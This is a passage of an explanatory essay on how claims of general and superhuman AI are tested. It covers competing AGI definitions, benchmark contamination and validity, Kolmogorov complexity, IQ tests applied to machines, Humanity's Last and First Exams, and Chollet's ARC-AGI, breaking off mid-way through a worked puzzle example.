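# Tests for general and superhuman AI that do not use people as the yardstick

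## What a claim of general or superhuman AI needs from a test

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of cognitive tasks that people can do. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds the best people across that range. People who claim that either has arrived usually point to test results, and most of the tests consist of questions that people wrote for people, or report scores relative to human scores. A smaller body of research tries to measure machine intelligence without using people as the yardstick. Some of it is based on algorithmic information theory, which studies the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. Other proposals use computer-generated puzzles with no upper limit on difficulty, problems that nobody has solved, or ratings from games that machines play against one another.

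The choice of test has begun to matter outside research. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI presented its model GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the era of AGI had begun. Astra had just set a record on a puzzle test run by the foundation ARC Prize, but the foundation wrote the same day that it was not claiming the model was AGI, according to Infobae's *¿La IA ya es de nivel humano?* (2026). Later that month a US executive order directed federal agencies to use "superintelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". For now the order keeps the old legal definition, which is so broad that it probably covers an ordinary spam filter.

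### What the two terms commit a speaker to

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes a well-educated adult as the standard: an AGI must have at least as wide a range of cognitive abilities as such a person, and be at least as good at using them. It splits cognition into ten domains, each worth a tenth of the total score, following the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory that underlies most modern intelligence tests. A system that solves all the tasks scores 100% and counts as AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things and retain them.

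Four months later, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, that AGI was already here. They start from a common informal definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do, and look for evidence in three tiers. According to Erika Johnson's account for the University of California, the first tier is adequate conversation and basic literacy; the second is olympiad gold medals, PhD-level problem solving in several fields and competent practical reasoning; and the third is revolutionary scientific discoveries. They argue that current language models meet the first two tiers, and they do not require the third because few humans would meet it.

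The disagreement comes from different definitions of AGI, not from the release of models newer than GPT-5. Hendrycks and colleagues require parity in every domain, so a single zero blocks the claim however high the other scores are. None of Johnson's tiers includes the retention of new memories, and Chen and colleagues regard instant learning as a demand that nobody makes of an individual human. A model that solved every olympiad problem but forgot each one overnight would therefore be AGI under one definition but not the other, even if everyone agreed on its test results. Verdicts on Astra divide in a similar way. According to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*, Forrester analysts class it as an early form of competent AGI because it learns, collaborates and builds tools, while the AGI Society finds the published evidence insufficient. The Society also separates abilities that a model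 has failed to show from abilities that nobody has tested, a distinction that is lost in a single percentage.

Both definitions take people as the model of generality, which is also open to dispute. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to using the well-educated adult as the standard, arguing that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way. Chen and colleagues set such views aside as too far from the usual discussion of AI.

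A claim of artificial superintelligence (ASI) must meet a higher standard than a claim of AGI, and it needs a different kind of evidence. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, places AGI at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, while an ASI must outperform large collectives of experts in virtually every domain of human activity. That second standard shifts as better tools make people more capable, and people who first built an ASI could then use it to match any ASI. The report therefore fixes the comparison: the system must reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work for ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. Nobody is going to run that experiment, so any claim of ASI in this sense has to be inferred from smaller-scale evidence.

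### From a score to a claim

A benchmark is a set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 benchmarks for language models and describes each as a chain: an abstract phenomenon, a task that stands in for it, a metric that scores the task, and a claim about the phenomenon. The inference to a claim about AGI has three steps, and each can fail even if the others hold.

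A test's items have to sample a domain. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bars calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score therefore does not predict how it would do with larger numbers. That gap is easy to fix by writing the same problems with larger numbers. But a random sample requires a description of the whole domain, and no one has one for "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do." *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) says that existing tests leave out much of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance, so they are weak even for comparing AI with people.

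Next, the score has to reflect an ability. A model may solve a problem but lose the mark because it put the answer in the wrong format; about a fifth of the benchmarks in the review require structured output. It is more troubling when a model scores well without having the ability. In the discussion under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin revives an old objection to the Turing test, that a large enough look-up table, with a stored reply for every possible input, would produce all the right outputs and have no intelligence. He concludes that behaviour alone never settles whether a system is intelligent, and that how the system came about is relevant evidence. The usual reply is that such a table would not fit in the visible universe. Maudlin considers that irrelevant, and he may be right about what "intelligence" means, but the reply is still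 useful to a tester. A table of feasible size would lack answers to new items drawn from a vast enough range, which is a reason to prefer tests that can supply such items.

Finally, the ability has to extend beyond the test's items. For people, testers have a long record of evidence that it does. Legg and Hutter (2007) note in *Universal Intelligence* that IQ scores predict academic performance and performance in other mentally demanding pursuits. This evidence about people does not carry over to a machine that gets the same score by other means.

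Three terms name what commonly goes wrong along this chain.

A test is *saturated* when the best systems score near the maximum and it no longer separates them. On ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize puzzle test, Astra reached 99.9% with one harness, the software that passes the puzzles to the model and manages its memory, so a better model could hardly score higher with that harness. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the neutral standard harness. Whether the test is saturated therefore depends on what counts as the system being tested. ARC Prize adds that a saturated benchmark is not proof of AGI.

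*Contamination* is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a system's training data. Developers have used GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, for years. Bean and colleagues cite an experiment in which models did markedly worse on newly written problems of the same kind, probably because the old ones were in their training data.

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the quality its users say it measures. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K to be a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school mathematics. Problems arise when someone reads the same score as a measure of logical reasoning. Only 53.4% of the articles in their review offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

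A test with a ceiling will saturate if systems keep improving, which has led to interest in tests without one. An *open-ended* test has no highest possible score or hardest item. An *increasing-complexity* test has items that the tester can make harder indefinitely along a defined scale. A rating from chess games between programs is open-ended, because a stronger program can always raise the top rating, but it is not increasing-complexity, because the tester has no defined scale for making opponents harder. Multiplication is a crude example of an increasing-complexity test, since adding a digit to each number always makes the next item harder. But one short procedure can solve every multiplication item given enough time and memory, so an endless supply of harder items does not necessarily test anything general.

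### Three questions about "human-agnostic"

A test is human-agnostic if it does not rely on people for its tasks, its scale or its answer key. It can meet one of these conditions and fail another, so the word is of little use until one splits it up:

1. Who chose the tasks?
2. Who set the scale?
3. Who checks the answers?

The definition of Hendrycks and colleagues relies on people for its tasks, scale and grading. The tasks come from batteries that psychologists wrote for human subjects, 100% marks the level of a well-educated adult, and human assessors judge whether a system has solved a task. Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of questions written by experts. People also supply the answer key, but the score is the percentage correct, which involves no human norm. People invented chess too, but when programs play each other, their own results determine their ratings, and a computer can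 apply the rules that decide who won.

A test's scale determines whether it can measure ability above the human level. Legg and Hutter point out that IQ is by definition relative to a group. Modern scores follow a bell curve with its mean at 100, which works for people because they differ within limits. Some machines could outperform others by many orders of magnitude, and each new generation of machines would shift the curve, so Legg and Hutter argue for an absolute measure. The "Levels of AGI", an influential scheme from Google DeepMind, has the same problem. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) describes a "Competent" system as one that performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" at the 90th, a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, and a "Superhuman" system as one that exceeds all humans. The scheme has no higher level, so two systems that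 both exceed all humans get the same label even if one is far more capable than the other.

A test that does not use people as the yardstick may not be enough to settle a claim of AGI by itself. Chen and colleagues accuse critics of anthropocentric bias for insisting that intelligence needs a body. Daniel Story, another commenter at Daily Nous, answers that their own definition is anthropocentric because it refers to what a human can do. He has a point, and it also applies to "superhuman". An absolute scale can show that one system ranks above another, but showing that a system ranks above people also requires measuring people on that scale or having some other good reason for placing them on it.

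### Measuring complexity without people

Legg and Hutter find a hint of where an absolute scale might come from in Raven's progressive matrices, a test in which the subject picks the picture that best continues a series of shapes. The right answer is the one predicted by the simplest pattern that fits the series. The test's designer ordinarily judges which pattern is simplest, but algorithmic information theory replaces that judgement with a numerical measure of simplicity.

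Take a universal computer U, that is, one able to run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. This is the reference machine. Its programs are strings of 0s and 1s, and no program forms the beginning of another, so U needs no extra marker for where a program stops. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program p that makes U output x and halt:

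K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

A 1,000-bit string that repeats 01 five hundred times has a short program, because the program needs only a loop, the pattern and the number 500. This might take, say, 60 bits on U. For a string that records 1,000 flips of a fair coin, a program can always quote the string in full, which takes 1,000 bits and a little overhead, but very probably no program is much shorter. There are 2^1000 strings of this length and fewer than 2^990 programs shorter than 990 bits, and each program outputs at most one string. So fewer than one string in 1,024 has a program that saves more than ten bits.

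Now let the coin write the program instead. The chance that the flips spell out a particular program p is 2^(−|p|), because each bit has to come up right. Adding these chances over every program that outputs x gives the *algorithmic probability* of x:

m(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over all p with U(p) = x

Our two strings are equally likely if coin flips choose their 1,000 bits directly, each with probability 2^(−1000). The alternating string becomes far more likely if the flips instead choose the bits of a program that prints the string. Its 60-bit program alone contributes 2^(−60), whereas the probability of a typical record of coin flips stays near 2^(−1000). Simple objects have high algorithmic probability, m, which gives a mathematical form to the preference for simple explanations on which Raven's test relies. To continue a series, one can compare m for the candidate continuations and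 pick the one with the highest value.

The *coding theorem*, which Leonid Levin proved in the 1970s, ties the two quantities together:

K(x) = −log₂ m(x), up to an additive constant that does not depend on x

The shortest program for x is one of the terms in the sum, so m(x) is at least 2^(−K(x)), and −log₂ m(x) is therefore at most K(x). Levin showed that K(x) is also at most −log₂ m(x) plus a constant. This is more surprising, because it means that a string can't get a high probability from many long programs without also having a short one. To see why, suppose we run all programs in parallel and add up the contributions of those that halt. The running totals approach m(x) from below, and we can use them to construct a code that gives each string a codeword of about −log₂ m(x) bits. A fixed decoder turns the codeword back into x, so the decoder and the codeword together are a program for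 x. This result gives a second way to estimate complexity, which is to run many random programs and count how often x comes out. In practice it works only for very short strings, because an output with probability 2^(−60) will practically never turn up.

All of this depends on U, and a different machine gives different lengths. The *invariance theorem* limits the damage. For any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that

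|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every string x

This is because an interpreter for V can be written to run on U. With the interpreter placed in front of V's shortest program for x, U will output x too, and the combined program is longer only by the interpreter's length. The same holds with the machines exchanged, and c is the length of the longer interpreter. The constant is the same for all strings, so it matters less as they get longer. But the theorem places no limit on how large c may be. One could build a universal machine that outputs our record of 1,000 coin flips when given a single bit, and on that machine the record would be simpler than the alternating string. For strings of the length that tests use, the constant can outweigh the differences the tester wants to measure. Genewein and colleagues concede that the choice of machine may be a practical problem as well as a theoretical one,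 and it can alter the ranking of the systems under test.

A harder problem is that no program can compute K(x) for every x. Suppose a 10,000-bit program could. One could then write a slightly longer program, of perhaps 11,000 bits, that goes through all strings in order, computes K for each, and outputs the first string whose complexity exceeds one million bits. Such a string must exist, because there are infinitely many strings and only finitely many programs of a million bits or fewer. The 11,000-bit program would therefore output a string that no program shorter than a million bits can output, which is a contradiction.

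Trying every program in order of length does not solve this problem, because some programs run forever and no general method can tell which. Any program that outputs x does give an upper bound on K(x), namely its own length, and a longer search may find a shorter program. The bound eventually falls to the true value, but in general no one can tell when it has. File compressors also give upper bounds, but these can be very loose. A standard compressor barely shortens the first million binary digits of π, although a program of a few hundred characters prints them all. A test that scores systems by Kolmogorov complexity must therefore use a computable estimate, which the test's designer chooses.

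## Exams and IQ tests written for people

Most claims about general AI rest on scores from exams or IQ tests written for people. Such tests can be short because people have so much in common. A driving test lasts about forty minutes and covers a few of the situations that a driver will meet. The examiner doesn't check whether the candidate can tell a child from a bin bag, or will still know tomorrow what a red light means, because practically every candidate can and will. A person's pass is therefore evidence of many abilities that the test doesn't check, but the examiner would have to check those abilities separately in a machine.

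MIT Technology Review's *IQ test result advanced AI machine matches four year old child's score* (2015) explains that an IQ score is relative to a group, so designers have to write new questions and collect new results for each age group. A test for adults reveals little about a ten-year-old, even though a ten-year-old has much more in common with an adult than a computer program does.

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, point out that ordinary IQ tests leave out some important elements of intelligence because almost everyone has them. Some of these elements appear in tests for young children, people with intellectual disabilities and animals. People can also score poorly because they lack an ability that the test assumes they have. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, give the example of Stephen Hawking, whose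 slow and limited means of expression would have held him back on a conventional intelligence test. A machine may likewise fail because it lacks something the test was never meant to measure, or pass without abilities that every human candidate has.

### A small program with an ordinary IQ score

*A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) describes a program that answers IQ test questions, which Sanghi wrote as an undergraduate project in about 960 lines of Perl code. The program searches a question for keywords to decide what type it is, then applies a fixed rule for that type. Given "7 10 13 16 ?", it checks whether the numbers form one of a few standard sequences, such as an arithmetic progression, and calculates the next term. For a puzzle like "wi..nt", which calls for two letters that end one word and begin another, it searches a list of 25,143 words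 for a pair that works, such as "re" for "wire" and "rent".

The program averaged 96.27 over twelve IQ tests, compared with a human average of about 100. It scored between 95 and 112.5 on eight tests by the psychologist Hans Eysenck, but only 59 and 60 on two others. Sanghi and Dowe found that it did well on tests that emphasize mathematics and pattern recognition, and badly on those that need general knowledge or an understanding of language.

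The program's developers reformatted most of the questions by hand, so that "wi..nt" became "2-wi-nt". For questions it could not take as input, such as those with pictures, they gave it the average score from random guessing, which is a fifth of a mark if there are five options. "Passing" therefore overstates what the program did, but the result still undermines the usual interpretation of an IQ score. We would expect a person who scored 107 on one of Eysenck's tests to be able to follow directions and pick the odd one out from a list, and the program had no code for either.

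In February 2011, after IBM's Watson had won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, Douglas Detterman of the journal *Intelligence* offered to have its editorial board devise a new battery of intelligence tests for the machine. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo replied that the board could surely find tests that the average person would pass and the Perl program would fail, but that an improved program would then force the board to find new ones, year after year. They compare this to the CAPTCHA, the distorted letters that websites have used to keep automated visitors out. Reading distorted letters separates people from the machines of the day, but it does not measure intelligence, and it stops working once somebody writes a program that can do it.

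Their other objection would apply even to questions that no programmer had seen. Psychometricians, who study mental measurement, usually judge how hard an item is by how many people fail it. They also use the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others, which they summarise in a general factor, *g*. An item that correlates strongly with *g* is a good indicator of general intelligence in people. Both methods need a population, and Dowe and Hernández-Orallo argue that there is no normative population of machines. A programmer can write a machine that fails the easy items and gets the hard ones right. The human correlations don't carry over to machines either. Completing a series is strongly related to *g* in people, yet the Perl program did better on it than on any other task. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo would derive an item's difficulty mathematically from the item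 itself.

The same objection applies to present-day language models, although they are very different from 960 lines of hand-written rules. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet describes how developers who know the kind of task in a test can solve it themselves and write the solution into the program. With a language model, nobody needs to do this deliberately, because the training data may already contain the questions. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) examines MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and finds signs of contamination in 13.8% of the questions under a conservative rule. Rewording the questions lowered the accuracy of six models by 7.0 percentage points on average, and by 19.8 points in law. A law student who understood the subject would not lose 20 points because of a change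 in wording. Still, a model with a high score would keep most of it after an average loss of 7 points, so familiar wording cannot fully explain high scores.

### Whether a test measures the same thing in a machine

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests and develop tests specific to AI. They compare the current practice to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but the robot has no pulse. In their view, a model's exam score describes its answers, but it measures intelligence only if the exam measures the same quality in models as it does in people. Psychometricians have a way to check this when they move a test from one group of people to another.

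The check starts from a model of how answers arise. Let ξ be a subject's true level of some trait and X_i the subject's score on item i. In the simplest version,

X_i = α_i + λ_i ξ + ε_i

Here α_i is a baseline, ε_i is noise, and λ_i, the *factor loading*, is how strongly the trait affects the answer. A test has *measurement invariance* between groups if subjects with the same ξ have the same distribution of answers whichever group they belong to. Without it, the same score can reflect different levels of the trait, or different traits.

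Sühr and colleagues checked whether a personality test measures the same traits in GPT-4 as in people. On one item, subjects rate how far they agree that they are "inventive". In a sample of 470 people, this item had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness, which means that the trait accounted for 36% of the variation in the answers (0.60 squared). The researchers then gave GPT-4 the whole test 100 times. The loading fell to 0.25, or about 6% of the variation, and the item's loadings on the other four personality traits were no higher. Most of the variation in GPT-4's answers to this item therefore came from something other than open-mindedness as defined in the test.

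Average scores would have hidden the problem. Human averages on such tests lie near the middle of the five-point scale, and designers include reversed items to catch people who agree with everything. If a model chooses "agree a little" for both "is outgoing" and "is quiet", it scores 4 on the first item and, after reversal, 2 on the second. Its average of 3 is close to the human average, but it would get the same score if its answers had nothing to do with the questions.

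This experiment is narrower than the argument it supports, because it tests only personality, uses one old model, and treats 100 runs of that model as 100 subjects, which Sühr and colleagues admit is disputable. It shows why nobody should assume that intelligence tests pass the check, but not that they fail it. Consistency is also a more basic problem. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychometric tests on language models, reports mixed results on reliability and notes that small changes in the prompt or in the order of the options can systematically shift the answers.

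High correlations between AI benchmarks do not show that the benchmarks measure general intelligence. Sühr and colleagues imagine a new benchmark whose designers say it measures general intelligence because models that do well on other benchmarks also do well on theirs. Scores on all of these benchmarks might instead reflect the amount of computation used in training. The mix of questions in a test can also affect which models look intelligent. MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so in a plain average, extra training in law raises the score far more than extra training in chemistry, and it would be odd to call the difference general intelligence.

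Sühr and colleagues propose finding the traits along which AI models actually differ and building tests for those. Unlike psychologists, researchers who test models can repeat a question with the options reordered, knowing that the model has no memory of the last attempt. They can also retrain the model on different data and see what changes. But calibrating a test still requires a population of subjects, and Sühr and colleagues leave open whether a model is one subject or a population that produces a different character for each prompt. A public leaderboard lists some 4,500 models, but many of them derive from very few originals. The models used for calibration might also be obsolete by the time the test was ready. AI-specific tests therefore still face the problem that Dowe and Hernández-Orallo identified, the lack of a suitable population to calibrate on.

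Sühr and colleagues accept Moritz Hardt's argument that benchmarks can still rank models reliably. When researchers rebuilt the test sets of two well-known image-recognition benchmarks, the models' accuracy changed considerably, but their ranking stayed much the same. This stability holds only for models trained on the same data, so it does not extend to comparisons between a model and a person, such as the claim that a model outperforms a doctor.

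### Humanity's Last Exam

By early 2025 the best models were scoring above 90% on MMLU, and the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI responded with a much harder exam. The preprint, *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), presents it as the final closed-ended benchmark of broad academic ability. The version in *Nature*, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), drops the word "final". The exam has 2,500 public questions in over a hundred subjects, 41% of them in mathematics. One question requires translating a Palmyrene inscription from a tombstone, and another requires knowing how many paired tendons a particular bone supports in hummingbirds. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed, with a $500,000 prize pool as an incentive.

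Contributors first had to test each question on several leading models. The system rejected questions that the models answered correctly, and it kept multiple-choice questions only if the models did worse on average than random guessing. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed this check, which human experts then reviewed and narrowed to the final set.

OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 8.0% on the finished exam and its GPT-4o scored 2.7%. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) remarks that the low scores were intended, and the developers say they are partly by design. The exam kept only questions that the models had got wrong. The developers attribute the scores above zero to chance, since a model that gets a question wrong one day may guess it right the next. On everything the experts submitted, the same models would have scored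 far above 8%. Only about one attempt in five stumped them, even though the contributors were trying to do so and had money at stake. That proportion is a rough guide, because some attempts were probably revised versions of earlier ones.

The selection also makes a later rise in scores hard to interpret. Suppose two equally able models, A and B, can each answer 6,000 questions from a pool of 10,000, and 5,400 of those are the same. If the designers discard every question A can answer, 4,000 remain. A scores zero on these, while B answers 600 and scores 15%. If B came out a year after A, scores would appear to rise from zero to 15% even though B is no more able than A. This exam filtered questions with several models, which reduces the effect because fewer questions remain that a different but equally able model could answer.

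Scores have risen much further than this effect is likely to explain. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 21.6% and GPT-5 reached 25.3%. Claude 4 Sonnet, which also came out after the exam, scored only 7.8%, so not being used to filter the questions did not guarantee a higher score. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* gives 48.4% for Gemini 3. *Humanity's Last Exam (benchmark)*, a secondary compilation on systems-analysis.ru, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at about 53% on the company Artificial Analysis's leaderboard in mid-2026. Some reported scores cover only the text questions or let the model search the web, so the scores do not form a single series. Most of the rise is probably real progress, but nobody can say how much. Developers of later models also had access to the public questions, which is why the organisers keep a private set to check for overfitting.

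The filter also accounts for some of the overconfidence the exam found in models. The organisers asked each model how confident it was in its answers, and most were far too confident. GPT-4o's calibration error, a measure of the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was an alarming 89%, and GPT-5's was 50%. But suppose a model is right on exactly 90% of the questions it answers with 90% confidence. If the designers keep only the questions it got wrong, it will look badly overconfident on those.

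Humanity's Last Exam resembles a CAPTCHA for experts, since its questions were selected so that current machines would fail them. It shows that there are thousands of questions that some expert could answer and the models of the time could not. People would look just as weak if machines wrote the questions and any that a panel of professors could solve were thrown out. According to the *Nature* article, a high score would show expert-level performance on closed-ended questions, but would not by itself suggest that a model can do independent research or is AGI.

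### Humanity's First Exam

The abilities that human examiners take for granted are mostly easy ones, and a harder exam does not test them. Google DeepMind released a benchmark of easy questions on 24 November 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes its 544 text and image prompts, which fall into 20 categories. In one prompt, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The prompts come in families of four, each with an original question and three close variants.

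The benchmark's main interest is in how often a model succeeds, and it scores the same prompts in two ways. *Pass@4* gives credit if at least one of four attempts is right, whereas *pass^4* gives credit only if all four are. For a model that answers a question correctly with probability p on each independent attempt,

pass@4 = 1 − (1 − p)^4  and  pass^4 = p^4

With p = 0.97, the first is more than 99.999% and the second is about 88.5%. A model can therefore look almost perfect by the first measure and still be unfit for a job in which every answer matters. The family versions of these scores also cover the variants, so a model cannot do well on the strict score by mastering a single wording.

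Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The best five answered between 96% and 98% of the prompts correctly at the first attempt. They all scored 100% on the lenient family measure but averaged 85.8% on the strict one. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on the strict measure, at 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The gap between the two measures ranged from 7.6 percentage points for the most consistent model to 80.1 for the least consistent. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols.

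Any system that makes occasional mistakes will show some gap, and so would a person who got each question right 97% of the time. It is more telling that models make such mistakes at all on questions this easy. An examiner has no reason to check whether a person who can do graduate-level mathematics can also count mugs. A model that can do the mathematics can still miscount the mugs, although first-attempt scores of 96% to 98% suggest that the two abilities usually go together.

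The designers also filtered this benchmark's questions. They kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They also required "shock value", meaning that a failure by a leading model had to look absurd. The scores therefore overstate how often models fail at everyday tasks in general, just as the first scores on the Last Exam understated what models knew. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports a three-week public competition with $50,000 in prizes for people who find more tasks that leading models fail.

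### The case for human psychometrics

Hendrycks and colleagues, whose definition of AGI requires a system to match a well-educated adult in ten domains, conclude instead that one can also test the shared human abilities that exams leave out. They start from people for two reasons. People are the only existing example of general intelligence, and the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory rests on more than a century of statistical work on how scores on different mental tests vary together. That work has divided general intelligence into broad abilities, and these into many narrow ones with their own tests. On a single hard exam, a model can make up for a weakness in one ability with strength in another, but separate tests make this harder.

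Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks instead of supplying a fixed set of questions, and anyone may grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. To guard against contamination, they advise graders to rephrase questions or use similar new ones. Each domain contributes up to 10 points:

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
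| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The profile shows weaknesses that an academic exam would miss. One of its memory tasks, for example, is to recall a grocery list from an earlier conversation. Hendrycks and colleagues warn of "capability contortions", in which a strength hides a weakness. A model that can hold an entire codebase in its working memory may seem to remember a project, but this takes a lot of computation and fails when a task requires weeks of accumulated experience. A search tool can likewise hide a model's tendency to make things up when it relies on its own memory, and GPT-5 scored zero on that part of the test.

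This is a good answer to the complaint that human tests take too much for granted. It is a weaker answer to Sühr and colleagues, although Olawale Salaudeen is an author of both papers. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that the theory's success with people cannot show whether the adapted items measure the same property in machines, or whether a score means the same thing for systems of different designs. In the speed domain, it probably does not. People with quicker reactions tend to score higher on other mental tests. A chatbot's reaction time depends partly on its hardware, so faster chips could raise its AGI score without enabling it to solve any new problems.

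The theory also comes from studying how people differ. Statistical analysis of test scores can't find an ability that everyone has to the same degree, because that ability produces no variation in the scores. Hendrycks and colleagues include some very basic tasks, but the ten domains may still omit something that all people share and a machine lacks.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes that the AI debate has made surprisingly little use of the psychometric literature, which already defines general intelligence. In that literature, *g* is derived from correlations across many test-takers, whereas the total AGI score is a weighted sum of ten marks for one system. Hendrycks and colleagues chose the weights and acknowledge that others would be reasonable. If long-term memory storage counted for half of the total and the other nine domains shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would drop from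 57% to about 32%. The researchers recommend reporting the whole profile, since a system could score 90% without being able to remember anything from one day to the next.

Despite these objections, people are still a valid reference for a claim about matching people, and this profile tests such a claim more thoroughly than any exam score does. It was not meant to measure ability beyond the human level. GPT-5 already has the full 10 points in mathematics, so a successor that proved theorems no human could prove would score the same.

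## ARC-AGI: puzzles chosen because people find them easy

Even a test that does not use people as the yardstick needs somebody to decide which tasks to include and how much weight to give each. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet argues that the only sensible choice at present is the range of tasks that matter to people. This is the best argument for keeping people as the yardstick. Chollet based a test on it, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI. People can solve its puzzles without practice, but AI systems mostly could not, at least at first.

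### Why Chollet keeps people as the reference

Chollet begins with the No Free Lunch theorem. Any two optimisation methods do equally well on average across all possible problems, weighted equally, so a method that beats chance on some problems must do worse than chance on others. He grants that this alone settles little, because the problems that arise in our universe are a special subset. A method that could handle all the problems in that subset would deserve to be called universal, and he asks whether human intelligence is such a method.

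He thinks not, and compares it with physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim and climb well, so a battery of sports tests would yield a general factor much like *g*. Yet the human body suits very few of the environments in the universe. Human minds have similar limits. People can quickly find a route through a few points on a flat map that is close to the shortest, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a crude rule that always goes to the farthest point. They pack shapes well in two dimensions, less well in three, and hardly at all in four.

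Chollet concludes that intelligence is always relative to a scope, meaning a set of tasks and the value we place on each. He argues that no scope is objectively right, and that human tasks are the only scope researchers can meaningfully assess for now. He therefore rejects Legg and Hutter's proposal to score every agent on one absolute scale.

His examples show that people are not universal problem-solvers, but a universal scale could reflect that by giving people a modest score. The theorem also doesn't directly challenge Legg and Hutter's measure, which gives simpler environments more weight. Chollet's more serious point is that somebody has to choose the weights, and a choice that ignores human concerns might rank a system highly even if it is useless for everything we care about. That is a good reason to use human tasks to test claims about AGI, but a weaker one for claims about superintelligence.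 Chollet allows that a machine could have a broader scope than people or learn more efficiently.

### Intelligence as efficiency

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills across a range of tasks, given what it knew beforehand, how much experience it needed and how far the tasks differ from that experience. He distinguishes it from skill because developers can produce skill with built-in knowledge or unlimited training data. For example, OpenAI's Dota 2 program had trained on 45,000 years of play when it beat top human players. Within days of its public release, non-champion players had found reliable ways to beat it.

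In simplified form, each task in the scope contributes

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

and a system's intelligence is the average of these contributions, weighted by the value of each task. Chollet defines the other three quantities with Kolmogorov complexity. Write K(x | y) for the length of the shortest program that outputs x when it has y as input. Let s be the shortest program that does the task well enough, t the shortest program that does perfectly on the training examples, and A the system before training. Then

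priors = 1 − K(s | A) / K(s)

generalisation difficulty = K(s | t, A) / K(s)

Priors are the share of the solution that the system has at the start. Generalisation difficulty is the share still missing given both the starting system and the simplest program that fits the examples. Experience is the relevant information that each training step offered and the system did not yet have, summed over all steps and also expressed as a fraction of K(s).

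Suppose s is 1,000 bits long and two systems each start with 200 bits of it, so their priors are 0.2. Both face a generalisation difficulty of 0.5 and reach the same skill. If the first needs experience worth 300 bits and the second needs 800, their ratios are 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 1 and 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5. The first system counts as twice as intelligent on this task. A system whose developer built in the whole solution would score zero, because nothing would be left to generalise.

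Since K is uncomputable, Chollet offers the formula as a guide to designing tests rather than something to calculate. He doesn't claim it is the one true definition of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, but accepts that such efficiency is one manifestation of it.

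Measuring everything a system already knows would be impractical, so Chollet tries to hold prior knowledge constant. His puzzles are supposed to require only *core knowledge*, a term from developmental psychology for what people seem to know from birth or soon after. It covers the ideas that objects persist and cannot pass through each other and that agents pursue goals, along with small numbers and basic geometry such as inside and outside. The puzzles use no words or learned symbols such as arrows. Chollet admits that psychologists have not settled what core knowledge includes and that his puzzles may not capture it well.

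### A puzzle worked through

An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, each with an input and an output. The test-taker has to work out the rule and construct the output for a new input. The very small example below is modelled on a puzzle in Chollet's paper. R is a red cell, B is a blue cell, and dots are empty cells.

```
Example 1    R . . . B   →   . . . R B
Example 2    . R . B .   →   . . R B .
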